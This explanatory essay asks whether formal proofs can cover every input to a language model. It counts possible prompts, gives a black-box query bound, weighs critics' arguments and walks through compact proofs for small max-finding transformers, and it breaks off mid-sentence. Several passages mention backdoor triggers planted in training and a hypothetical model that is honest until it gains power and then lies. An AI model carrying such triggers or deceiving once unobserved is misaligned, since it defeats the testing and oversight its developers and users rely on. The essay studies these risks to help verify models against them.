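# Can guarantees that cover every possible input extend from toy networks to language models?

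## What it means to check every input, and how fast a language model's inputs multiply

Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a system behaves as intended, whereas ordinary testing only runs the system and looks for faults. Such a proof needs a specification, an exact statement of the property to be proved, and an input domain, the set of inputs the statement covers. Chip designers and makers of safety-critical software have used these proofs for decades. Researchers have since tried to extend them to neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents.

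A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The vocabulary size, v, is the number of different tokens in the vocabulary, and the context length, k, is the number of tokens the model takes in at once. To produce a reply, a program picks a next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

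Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the tokens up to that point, and a small network then processes each token's list separately.

### Running everything as a proof

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) write the goal of verification as the claim that R(M(w)) = 1 for every w in D, where M is a model, D is a domain of inputs, and R is a test that returns 1 when an output is acceptable. A proof of such a claim is a universal guarantee.

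When D is finite, we can get such a guarantee by running the model on every member of D and applying the test each time. This method, called enumeration or brute force, gives a full mathematical proof, because the universal claim is equivalent to a list of claims about single inputs and each run settles one of them. It requires that the model always give the same output for the same input and that a computer can evaluate R. It doesn't require anyone to understand why the network works. Enumeration is a black-box method, meaning that it only runs the model, whereas a white-box method also reads the weights.

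Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked every input for a very small case. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each number is one token, so v = 64 and k = 4, and there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running all of them took about 2^47, or 1.4 × 10^14, arithmetic operations per network. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, and this figure has no sampling error because every input was tested.

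In the framework of Gross and colleagues, a proof has two parts: a calculation that takes in the weights and returns a number, and a general argument that, for any network of this kind, the number can never exceed the network's true score. For enumeration, the general argument is trivial because the true score is defined as the average over all inputs, which is what the calculation returns. The record of the calculation therefore makes up almost the whole proof, and its length limits the method. Gross and colleagues found enumeration feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers, and a fifth number would have multiplied the runs by 64. They also built much shorter proofs for the same networks by studying the weights.

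A sample of runs, even a large one, proves much less. A network with the average accuracy gets about 13,400 of the 16,777,216 inputs wrong. Someone who tries 1,000 inputs at random will see no errors about 45% of the time, since 0.9992 to the power 1,000 is roughly 0.45. That person can then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which could mean as many as about 50,000 wrong answers. If the network failed on a single input, 1,000 random runs would miss it 99.994% of the time.

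Running a function on more inputs leaves fewer unchecked, but runs alone can't guarantee its behavior on every input until all of them have been tried. Two functions can agree on 16,777,215 inputs and differ on the one that remains. Agarwal and colleagues state the general version, that a sound verifier (one that never certifies something false) with only black-box access needs, in the worst case, a number of runs proportional to the number of possible inputs.

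### How much a guarantee covers

The universal claim "this network always outputs the largest number" is false for any of these networks that makes a single mistake. A weaker statement can still be true and worth proving. The theorems of Gross and colleagues have the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where t is an input drawn from a stated probability distribution, l is the correct answer, f is a score for the model's output, and E is the average over the distribution. With f equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is a lower bound on accuracy. This is a distributional guarantee: it concerns how often a property holds, and it names the distribution. If every input has some chance of being drawn, a bound of b = 1 is the same thing as a universal guarantee. Anything below 1 leaves a remainder of failures, and the theorem does not locate them.

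The choice of distribution can greatly affect the error rate. Gross and colleagues drew all four numbers uniformly. They also found that the part of the network that copies a number to the output is dependable only for numbers above roughly 6 or 7. Only 2,401 sequences, about 0.014% of the domain, consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so errors on them barely change a uniform average. A user who sent only such sequences could see a far higher error rate without contradicting the accuracy bound.

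A guarantee can also be local or global, independently of whether it is universal or distributional. A local guarantee covers the neighbourhood of one input. The standard example, from image recognition, is a guarantee that no pixel change below a certain size alters the label of a particular photograph. Gross and colleagues note that most earlier work on verifying neural networks proved local properties, while their own theorems are global, covering the whole domain.

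For text, one reasonable neighbourhood is the set of prompts that differ from a given prompt in a single token. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257 (the figures for the model in the next part), that set has 1,024 × 50,256 = 51,462,144 members, few enough for a computer to check them all. This would prove by brute force a guarantee about a real language model that holds for every prompt in the set. The guarantee would not cover prompts outside that small set, and a new user's prompt would almost certainly be outside it.

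### Counting the prompts

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example for counting inputs because it is well documented and small by current standards. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and merges frequent sequences into longer units, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word several. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) noticed that a simple version of this procedure wasted vocabulary on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they stopped it from merging letters with punctuation. Because the tokenizer can always fall back on single bytes, the model accepts any string, and its input domain includes computer code, misspellings, every written language and gibberish.

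Radford and colleagues describe a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens. It has about 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts, 1.3 × 10^14 three-token prompts and 6.4 × 10^18 four-token prompts. The number of full-length prompts is 50,257^1,024, or about 10^4814. All the shorter prompts together add only about one fifty-thousandth to that number.

Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 160K (163,840) tokens and a context of 1,048,576 tokens. That allows about 10^5,467,716 full-length inputs, a number that would take more than a thousand pages to write out in full. This count excludes images, which the model also accepts.

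As a rule of thumb, a transformer performs about two operations per token for each weight in use, one multiplication and one addition. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights (the original paper lists 117 million, a miscount that OpenAI later corrected), so one token takes roughly 2.5 × 10^8 operations. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, so one token takes about 2.1 × 10^11 operations. The table assumes that the program also reuses work on prompts that begin alike. After processing the first three tokens once, it can try every possible fourth token without processing the first three again.

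| Prompt length | Prompts, GPT-2 | Operations, smallest GPT-2 | Prompts, Kimi K3 | Operations, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,257 | 1.3 × 10^13 | 163,840 | 3.4 × 10^16 |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 × 10^9 | 6.3 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^10 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| 3 tokens | 1.3 × 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 9.1 × 10^26 |
| 4 tokens | 6.4 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 7.2 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^32 |
| Full context | 10^4814 | 10^4822 | 10^5,467,716 | 10^5,467,727 |

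Suppose a verifier has a budget of 10^27 operations to check a model from 2019 that has about a thousandth as many active weights as Kimi K3. That budget is about twice the largest known training run, which the research institute Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations, for the model Grok 4. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic puts most of the Claude models it released in 2026 at no more than 10^26.

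This budget covers every three-token prompt to the smallest GPT-2 about 30,000 times over, but not every four-token prompt. Without reusing the computation for shared openings, checking every four-token prompt would take four times as much computation. For Kimi K3, the same budget just about covers every three-token prompt, which is the length of "What is the".

Faster machines help very little. With a budget of B operations and a cost of c per token, enumeration reaches a length of about

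n = log(B/c) / log(v).

For the smallest GPT-2 and B = 10^27, this gives 3.96 tokens. The limit grows with the logarithm of the budget, so multiplying the budget by a million adds only log(10^6)/log(50,257), or about 1.3 tokens, which raises the limit to a little over five. Reaching GPT-2's full context this way would require a budget about 10^4795 times larger.

Vocabulary size affects the number of possible inputs much less than length does. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the tokenizers of several models, whose vocabularies range from 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 to 200,019 for gpt-oss. A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens, and the extra weights it needs add little to a model that already has more than 100 billion. At a context of 1,024 tokens, moving from the smaller vocabulary to the larger raises the number of inputs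 from about 10^4624 to about 10^5428, whereas doubling the context squares the number. Between GPT-2 and Kimi K3, the context grew by a factor of 1,024 and the vocabulary by a factor of about three.

Even the prompts a person could plausibly write, which matter most in practice, are too numerous to check one by one, although nearly all of the possible inputs are nonsense. If grammar and good sense left only two acceptable choices for each token in a 1,024-token prompt, there would still be 2^1,024 prompts, or about 10^308. Nonsense is also hard to exclude from a guarantee, because anyone can paste it into a chat window, and a person trying to make a model misbehave has no reason to write sensibly.

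A language model outputs a set of probabilities, from which a program usually picks the next token at random, so running each prompt once would miss other replies that the same prompt can produce. An exhaustive check has to examine the probabilities for the prompt and for every continuation the program might generate. This adds no new inputs to the count as long as the prompt and reply fit in the context together, because a prompt plus part of a reply is already one of the token sequences being counted. But it does make the specification harder to write. "The largest of the four numbers gets the highest score" is a property of one set of scores, whereas "the reply contains no working exploit" concerns hundreds of tokens in a row, and someone has to turn it into a test that a computer can apply.

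### What remains when enumeration is out

The arithmetic above applies only to proof by trying every input. Because the domain is finite, a computer with unlimited resources could determine whether a model meets any exact specification on every input. The obstacle is the length of the proof, but a large domain does not always require a long proof. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. This proof uses the structure of the expression and does not try any value of n. A comparable proof about a language model would have to use structure in its weights, or else restrict the domain to a set that a short rule describes, an option that Agarwal and colleagues recommend for practical verification. Whether trained weights contain enough usable structure is an open question, and researchers disagree about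 it.

If no such argument exists, a developer has to fall back on local and distributional guarantees. Suppose someone established that GPT-2 violates a specification on no more than one in a trillion of its full-length inputs. That would be an excellent result in most engineering, but as many as 10^4802 prompts could still break the specification. This might hardly matter for ordinary users, provided that their prompts resemble the stated distribution. But an attacker, or someone who hid a trigger in the model during training, can deliberately choose a prompt that breaks it. If the trigger is one particular sequence of ten tokens, a random ten-token prompt matches it with a probability of about 10^-47, while the person who planted it can type it on the first try. Only a guarantee over the whole domain would exclude that case, so the question is whether any method other than enumeration can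 provide one.

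## The case that guarantees over all inputs cannot reach language models

Critics of universal guarantees raise two problems. The first is that a proof has to cover every prompt, and there are far too many to try. The second is that someone has to define "safe" exactly before anyone can prove that a model is safe. Solving one doesn't solve the other. A method that easily covered all 10^5,467,716 full-length inputs to Kimi K3 still would not define harm. On the other hand, "the model never ranks this token first" is an exact specification that refers to nothing outside the model, and it is hard to prove mainly because there are so many prompts.

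### Running the model without reading it

Agarwal and colleagues state their lower bound for black-box verifiers without proving it, but the proof is short. Suppose the domain has N inputs and a verifier certifies a model M after running it on fewer than N of them. Let u be an input the verifier never tried, and let M′ be a function that agrees with M everywhere except at u, where its output breaks the specification. The verifier chooses each input using only the outputs it has already seen. M and M′ give the same outputs on every input it tried, so it makes the same choices for M′ and certifies it too. But M′ violates the specification, so the verifier is not sound. A sound black-box verifier therefore can't certify a model until it has run the model on all N inputs.

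Random choices and a small error rate hardly help. Suppose the verifier makes q runs, and we want it to certify a flawless model with probability at least 1 − δ and a flawed one with probability at most δ. When it examines a flawless M, there must be some input u that it tries with probability at most q/N. It will then certify the M′ that fails only at u with probability at least 1 − δ − q/N. Keeping that figure at or below δ requires

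q ≥ (1 − 2δ)N.

With δ at 1%, the verifier still has to run 98% of the domain.

The proof assumes that the verifier has access only to outputs. M and M′ behave identically on every input the verifier tried, but their weights differ, so a verifier that reads the weights might be able to tell them apart.

GPT-2 is a simple example of what reading the weights can add. The smallest version scores each token with a weighted sum of 768 numbers. Just before that, it rescales a list of 768 numbers so that their squares add up to at most 768, whatever the prompt, and then applies fixed multipliers and offsets. The weights therefore set an upper and a lower limit on every token's score. If an engineer adds a final step that lowers one token's score by more than the gap between the highest upper limit and the lowest lower limit, that token can never rank first. Computing these limits takes about 10^8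 operations, against 10^4822 for enumeration, and the result covers every full-length prompt.

This would be a universal guarantee about a real language model, but a very weak one. It holds only because the engineer built the property into the last step, and it does not cover what the model does with the other 50,256 tokens. Still, it shows that the query bound applies to one way of gathering evidence, not to proof in general.

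The bound also assumes that M′ could be the function under test. That assumption can fail for a function known to be a straight line, because two runs determine it everywhere. But nobody has found a comparably strong restriction on what a transformer can compute. People can also train a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a hidden trigger, which comes close to building M′ on purpose.

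Agarwal and colleagues' method runs into the same exponential growth. They approximate a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a numerical weight on each move between them, because verification tools for automata already exist. To build it, they fill in a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length, running the model on each row string joined to each column string. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum length of two tokens, the table would have about 6.4 × 10^18 entries, roughly the number of four-token prompts. Their statistical test of whether a model matches an automaton uses samples and establishes a match only up to a tolerance, so rare failures remain possible.

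### From "too many to test" to "impossible to know"

In his Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan uses the number of cases to draw a much stronger conclusion, that nobody can reliably align a language model with human values. The article summarises his paper in the journal AI & Society, which he presents as a proof of this claim.

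Arvan's first argument is about scale. A chessboard has only 64 squares but allows, by his figures, at least 10^111 possible moves, and a language model is vastly more complex. The prompts users can give it and the situations they can place it in are endless. Tests cover a tiny part of these, and some of the most important situations, such as real control over critical infrastructure, are too dangerous to test.

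He then argues that any set of test results fits infinitely many functions. For example, a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lie from then on. Both functions fit all the data from before that moment, so Arvan concludes that no research can establish which one the model has learned. That date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a future one. He expects that society will have to manage AI as it manages people, through police, armies and social incentives.

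The example adapts a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far fits the hypothesis "emeralds are green", but also fits "emeralds are green until a certain future date and blue afterwards".

Arvan calls the number of possible prompts uncountable, but it is finite for a model with a fixed vocabulary and context length. Situations in the outside world may be uncountable, but they reach the model only as tokens, and two situations that produce the same tokens produce the same scores. This doesn't weaken his argument much, since nobody can test 10^4814 prompts either.

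He is also right that passing tests does not guarantee that untested cases will pass. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who tested only the first forty values would have seen no sign of this failure.

But a proof can settle cases that no one has tested. Without the 41, the formula is n² + n, and a short proof shows that this is even for every whole number n. The proof also rules out the hypothesis that n² + n is even only up to some enormous n, even though that hypothesis fits every case anyone has checked.

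Engineers do the same with machines. In an online discussion of chip design, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a formal verification of a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another. The proof took 7.5 hours of computing. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 10^22 years. By Arvan's reasoning, nobody could know that the circuit won't divide wrongly on some untested pair. The proof rules this out by using the structure of the circuit, which the engineers designed and split into manageable parts.

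Arvan partly anticipates this in the AI & Society paper. He argues that language models are so complex that researchers have to interpret them largely by observing their outputs and internal activity. That is a fair objection to any study that generalises from observations of a network processing a few thousand prompts, since those observations are also a sample. But anyone who has the weights has the complete definition of the function, and a proof from the weights would exclude the time-limited rival just as algebra excludes the rival about n² + n.

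Arvan also concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because infinitely more misaligned functions fit any body of evidence. But inferring a probability from a count of functions requires some reason to treat the functions as equally likely, and training heavily favours some over others.

How much of the argument holds depends on whether trained weights have structure that a proof can use. In a table of 10^4814 unrelated random answers, checking a claim about all the answers would require reading every one. GPT-2 is not such a table, since its 124 million weights fit in about half a gigabyte. But a short definition does not guarantee a short proof. Cryptographers write hash functions that fit on a page and scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to predict the output except by running them. If trained networks are like that in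 the respects that matter for safety, running the model is all that anyone can do, and Arvan is right that no feasible number of runs can exclude a rare trigger. That conclusion rests on an empirical premise about trained networks, which the number of possible prompts does not establish.

Some impossibility claims come instead from computability theory, the study of what no program can compute. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI will never take an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects to popular accounts that took this to mean that every complex AI system must have unintended consequences. If those accounts were right, putting resources into the well-established field of formal verification would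 also make little sense.

The theorems behind such claims rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. They still allow proofs about particular programs, and a language model with a finite context always finishes its calculation. Omohundro similarly argues that people who want verified systems can design them to be verifiable, so they don't need a method that works on arbitrary software.

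### Reasoning about billions of weights

Reading the weights avoids the query bound only if someone can reason about them at a realistic scale. In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) gives the difficulty of doing so as the first of three reasons for scepticism. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library that tests software on randomly generated inputs. He supports formal verification as one part of a portfolio, but objects to papers that promise too much.

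Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. Rounding is another difficulty, because computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In ordinary arithmetic, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 and 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) both equal 1, but in standard floating-point arithmetic the second equals 0 because −10^20 + 1 rounds to −10^20. A proof that treats the weights as real numbers therefore describes a slightly different function from the one the computer runs, and Hatfield-Dodds considers the proof's conclusions completely irrelevant.

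That seems too strong. A proof can bound the total rounding error, and it stays valid if the property holds by more than that bound. In the GPT-2 example, the engineer could lower the token's score a little further to create that margin. Rounding is a serious problem when margins are thin, as when two tokens have such close scores that rounding decides which ranks first.

Size is a harder problem. A common way to cover many inputs at once is to replace each number in the calculation with a range that is sure to contain it, then pass the ranges through the network. The final range is sure to contain the true output, but the ranges widen along the way because the method does not track how the numbers depend on one another. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the method subtracts one range from the other and gets a range from −1 to 1. After many layers, the final range may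 be so wide that it permits every possible output.

Agarwal and colleagues see a similar weakness in global Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much a network's output can change relative to a change in its input. The limits for successive layers multiply. If each of twelve layers could triple a difference, the bound for the whole network would allow a factor of 3^12, or 531,441, even if the network never amplified a difference between real inputs by nearly that much.

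Developers can instead train a network to have a small bound, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that this lowers accuracy and makes attention less able to focus sharply on some tokens and ignore others, as it must. They add that the bounds measure distance between the lists of numbers that represent tokens, whereas a guarantee about text concerns discrete strings.

Omohundro, who disagrees with most of the talk, largely concedes this point. Researchers have used ranges and related geometric shapes to prove properties of simpler networks, but Omohundro does not expect the approach to be practical for transformers and suggests checking a model's proposed actions instead. So a leading advocate of formal methods and a leading critic agree that existing general-purpose tools won't verify a large language model directly. Neither has shown that better methods are impossible. Gross and colleagues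 took a different approach, building short proofs by studying the weights of their small networks, and Hatfield-Dodds's remark about general tools does not settle how far that approach can go.

### Proofs about the world outside the model

The remaining objections would apply even to a system with only one possible input. Dickson (2024) directs them at two proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a LessWrong post. The first, from Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, would let powerful AI systems run only with machine-checked proofs that they will obey set rules. The second, the guaranteed safe AI framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), checks an AI's outputs against a mathematical model of the world.

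Dickson starts from the premise that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for deriving what will happen. Engineers formally verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered faults in the software's internal design, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even a perfect software proof would not address the other 80% or so.

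Dickson argues that even with good rules, the serious threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict its effects on a human body of some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell of two billion atoms. A proof would also need accurate data about the starting conditions, and mapping one millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

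Dickson concludes that strong proofs about physical outcomes are out of reach in the near term, and that AI will not change this until it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but places the main difficulty in modelling and specification, which come before the proof. Rapid progress in automated theorem proving since 2024 therefore does not refute the argument.

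Omohundro wrote the longest replies in the comments. In one, Omohundro cites the physicist Sean Carroll to argue that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, already describes everything in ordinary human experience. That combined theory holds for energies below about 10^11 electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

Another commenter objected that nobody can calculate everyday phenomena from these laws. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and often choose them based on experiments. A third commenter agreed with Omohundro about the physics, arguing that a computer with unlimited computing power could derive the freezing point of water from the Standard Model, but expected to agree with the sceptics about formal verification.

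Carroll's own view supports the distinction. In *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood* (2010), he says that physicists are nowhere near a complete understanding of how the basic laws play out in the real world. The appeal to physics therefore answers the claim that everyday matter has no complete rules, but it doesn't provide a usable proof about a human body.

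The same gap is clearer in a language model. Its weights are a complete set of rules and its prompt is an exactly known starting condition, so Dickson's complaints about missing laws and poor data do not apply to the calculation itself. Researchers can still prove little about the model's behavior that holds for every prompt.

Omohundro also argues that a proof need not simulate anything. For example, a weight on an ideal spring obeys m·d²x/dt² = −kx, where m is its mass, x its displacement and k the stiffness of the spring, so its total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², with v the speed, never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, one line of algebra shows that x can never exceed √(2E/k) in either direction. A commenter thought it highly unlikely that complex neural networks would simplify so neatly. Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict, but maintained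 that engineers can constrain them and prove that the constraints hold.

Much of the disagreement is about which specification to prove. Omohundro says that nobody needs to prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless. A synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from a biosafety board, and the proof would then have to show that the machine enforces this rule. That is far easier to prove, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are harmful.

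One commenter used ordinary software to illustrate the general difficulty. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its allotted memory. It is much harder to prove that the program's harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in another organization's database, because the specification would have to describe every way the rest of the internet can go wrong.

Agustín Martinez Suñe challenged a different premise, that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Under the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee can be a proved limit on the probability of harm. Dickson replied that a 1% limit on the chance of producing a bioweapon is not an interesting guarantee, and that Dalrymple and colleagues expect adversaries to search for weaknesses. This reply is strong against a limit of 1% but much weaker against a limit of, say, one in a trillion, provided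 that the probability model allows for an adversary who chooses the inputs.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered Dickson's points about models and data in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a proof needs a world model that is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do and perhaps more. The model does not have to be exact. One that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the temperature, and it may not need complete data about the starting conditions.

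This is a good answer to the demand for complete data, but a model can be sound and still useless, since "the temperature could be anything" is never wrong. One critic, who had attended the workshop where the framework paper was drafted, replied that claims to have feasible overapproximations with real content were "risible", and asked for a demonstration. Ammann points to a table-tennis robot that engineers trained in simulation, using three imaginary springs in place of the bat's soft rubber. The robot beats most human players, but she acknowledges that the springs have no certified limit on their error.

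Dickson's last objection is that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot directly verify that it describes the chatbot they are using. Nor can they directly verify that a machine's circuits match the design, from which they may differ. Dickson expects such guarantees to require continuous inspection of hardware and software, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. The objection would apply even to a flawless proof about every prompt, because someone could swap the weights after the proof was finished.

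The second reason in Hatfield-Dodds's talk, which is close to Dickson's, is that a proof that a system is safe according to a world model leaves open whether the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. Ammann replies that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets other people examine them. Both can be right, because an assumption that is written down is easier to criticise but may still be false.

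Hatfield-Dodds's third reason concerns a proposal to have AI write formally verified software and use it in place of general AI systems. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes such software but doubts that it can replace those systems. Explicit programs are unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned models for those. And an AI built only as a tool becomes an agent as soon as someone runs a simple loop of code that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answers. Omohundro would keep the learned models but require them to supply a proof with each solution, which a separate program would check before the solution takes effect. The check would cover only the solutions submitted to it, and the model's behaviour on every other prompt would remain unproved.

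## The case that understanding the weights makes the proof short

A verifier that only runs a model has to try nearly every input, but one that also reads the weights may need to try fewer. Gross and colleagues measured how much work reading the weights can save on their small networks that output the largest of four numbers. They used mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it carries out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the study, hopes that people who understand a network deeply enough could verify that it will not behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw.

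A network's accuracy can be proved without understanding its weights, by running it on some of its possible inputs. If it answers correctly on half of them, this proves only that its accuracy is at least 50%, because the other half could all be wrong. With a tenth of the inputs, the best provable lower bound is 10%. Jason Gross, who led the study, described this linear relationship between effort and proved accuracy as the baseline in an interview, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025). The study's hypothesis was that someone who understands the weights can prove more with less computation.

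### The theorem and the length of its proof

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, each combining a calculation on the weights with a general argument that the result, b, never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The team studied one network closely, designed the strategies around what they found, and ran them on all 151 networks. If another network had worked differently, the theorem about it would still have been true, but b would have been low, perhaps 0.

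Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in its calculation, because the record of that calculation makes up almost the whole proof. This measures the work of checking a proof and leaves out the work of finding it. Gross says in the interview that the time people spend studying a network normally doesn't count. He also says that the team wrote the general arguments on paper and the calculations as ordinary numerical code, though a proof assistant could handle both. The arguments treat the weights as real numbers, but the code rounds them. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to bound the difference but left that work for later, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection about floating-point numbers still applies to these proofs.

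### Taking the network apart

Each network has 8,320 weights, a single attention step and no MLP, the small network that follows attention in an ordinary transformer. Each was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the domain, so a bound on accuracy over the whole domain mostly covers sequences it never trained on.

With so few parts, the whole calculation reduces to looking up numbers in tables and taking one weighted average. Call the four numbers t₁ to t₄. The network gives each candidate answer y a score, and the highest score wins:

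score(y) = Σᵢ aᵢ · copy(tᵢ, y) + direct(t₄, y)

aᵢ = e^attend(t₄, tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^attend(t₄, tⱼ)

Here attend, copy and direct are 64-by-64 tables that can be computed from the network's weights by multiplying matrices. Each aᵢ is the share of attention that the number tᵢ receives, and the four shares add up to 1. The last number, t₄, has a special role because the network produces its answer at that position. Two smaller tables, left out of the formula, adjust attention and copying according to each number's position in the sequence.

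Gross and colleagues then examined what the trained tables contain:

- **Attention.** The entries barely depend on the last number and rise steadily with the number that receives the attention, by 1.236 per step on average. Since e^1.236 is about 3.44, each number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number just below it.
- **Copying.** Attention to a number mostly raises the score of that same number. Its own entry exceeds the others in its row by about 21.7 on average, although for numbers below about 7 it is not always the largest.
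- **Direct path.** The entries are small, about 2.5 in size, and matter little.
- **Position.** These entries are smaller still. Setting the position part of attention to zero changes the average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

The algorithm is therefore to attend to the largest number and copy it. For the sequence 30, 27, 25, 20, the average figures give 30 about 97.4% of the attention, 27 about 2.4%, 25 about 0.2% and 20 almost none.

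This explanation is good, but it isn't yet a proof. It describes typical entries, and a network could fit it closely while making mistakes wherever an untypical entry matters. Researchers often test such explanations by ablation, which means replacing the supposedly unimportant parts, for instance with zeros, and checking that performance holds up. Setting the position entries to zero in this way shows that they hardly affect average accuracy, but a proof can't simply drop them, because they are part of the network that runs.

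Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation instead. They replace each part that they do not understand, or that would take too much computation, with the values that would hurt performance most. If the altered network still gets a sequence right, so does the real one. For the position part of copying, for example, they assume all the attention falls on whichever position most favours the wrong answer. This is unrealistic, but it weakens the guarantee only slightly because the entries in that part are so small.

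### Reducing all sequences to pure ones

The first shortcut uses a property of weighted averages. Take a sequence whose largest number is 5, and pick one particular wrong answer. Suppose attending to a 5 puts that wrong answer 7 points behind the right one, attending to a 4 puts it 20 points ahead, and attending to a 3 puts it 40 ahead. Let the attention weights be 9 for a 5, 3 for a 4 and 1 for a 3. Ignoring position and the direct path, the wrong answer's lead in three sequences is:

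| Sequence | Weighted sum | Total weight | Lead of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 5 | 2·3·20 − 2·9·7 = −6 | 24 | −0.25 |
| 3, 3, 5, 5 | 2·1·40 − 2·9·7 = −46 | 20 | −2.30 |
| 4, 3, 5, 5 | 3·20 + 1·40 − 2·9·7 = −26 | 22 | −1.18 |

The weighted sum and total weight for the mixed sequence 4, 3, 5, 5 are each halfway between those for 4, 4, 5, 5 and 3, 3, 5, 5. Dividing the sum by the weight therefore gives a value between the values for the other two sequences. So if the network gets those two right, it must also get the mixed sequence right, and there is no need to run the network on it.

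Gross and colleagues prove this in general, including the effect of position on attention, and call the property convexity. They define a pure sequence as one with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. If the network is right on every pure sequence with a given maximum, a given last number and one other number from a set S, then it is right on every sequence with the same maximum and last number whose other numbers all come from S.

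A cruder argument would let attention fall anywhere, so all of it could go to the 3 in the example. That would put the wrong answer 40 points ahead, and no sequence would pass. Gross and colleagues confirm that this version guarantees only 0% accuracy. The better argument works because it tracks the link between how harmful a number is and how much attention it draws. In the example, a 3 does more harm than a 4 per unit of attention but draws only a third as much attention.

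The order of the numbers still matters slightly, so the proof also takes the worst case over orders, for which checking two extreme arrangements is enough. For four numbers from 0 to 63, this leaves 178,816 cases to check, about 1% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

Counting is then simple. Suppose the last number is 20, one of the first three is the maximum, 50, and the other two are smaller. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences. The calculation tries each of the 50 possible values for both of the smaller numbers at once. If 48 values pass, it certifies 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences after 50 checks. The other 588 count as failures, even though the network may get most of them right.

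Adding up all the cases gives an average proved accuracy of 95.3%, compared with a true accuracy of 99.92%. The calculation takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than enumeration's 2^47, partly because it has fewer cases and partly because it computes the tables once and reuses them. With the same number of operations, enumeration would check four sequences.

Because the cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Its cost grows as v³k², whereas enumeration has k in the exponent, at v^(k+1)·kd, where d is the length of the lists of numbers inside the network (32 here). They tested the difference by training further networks to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers:

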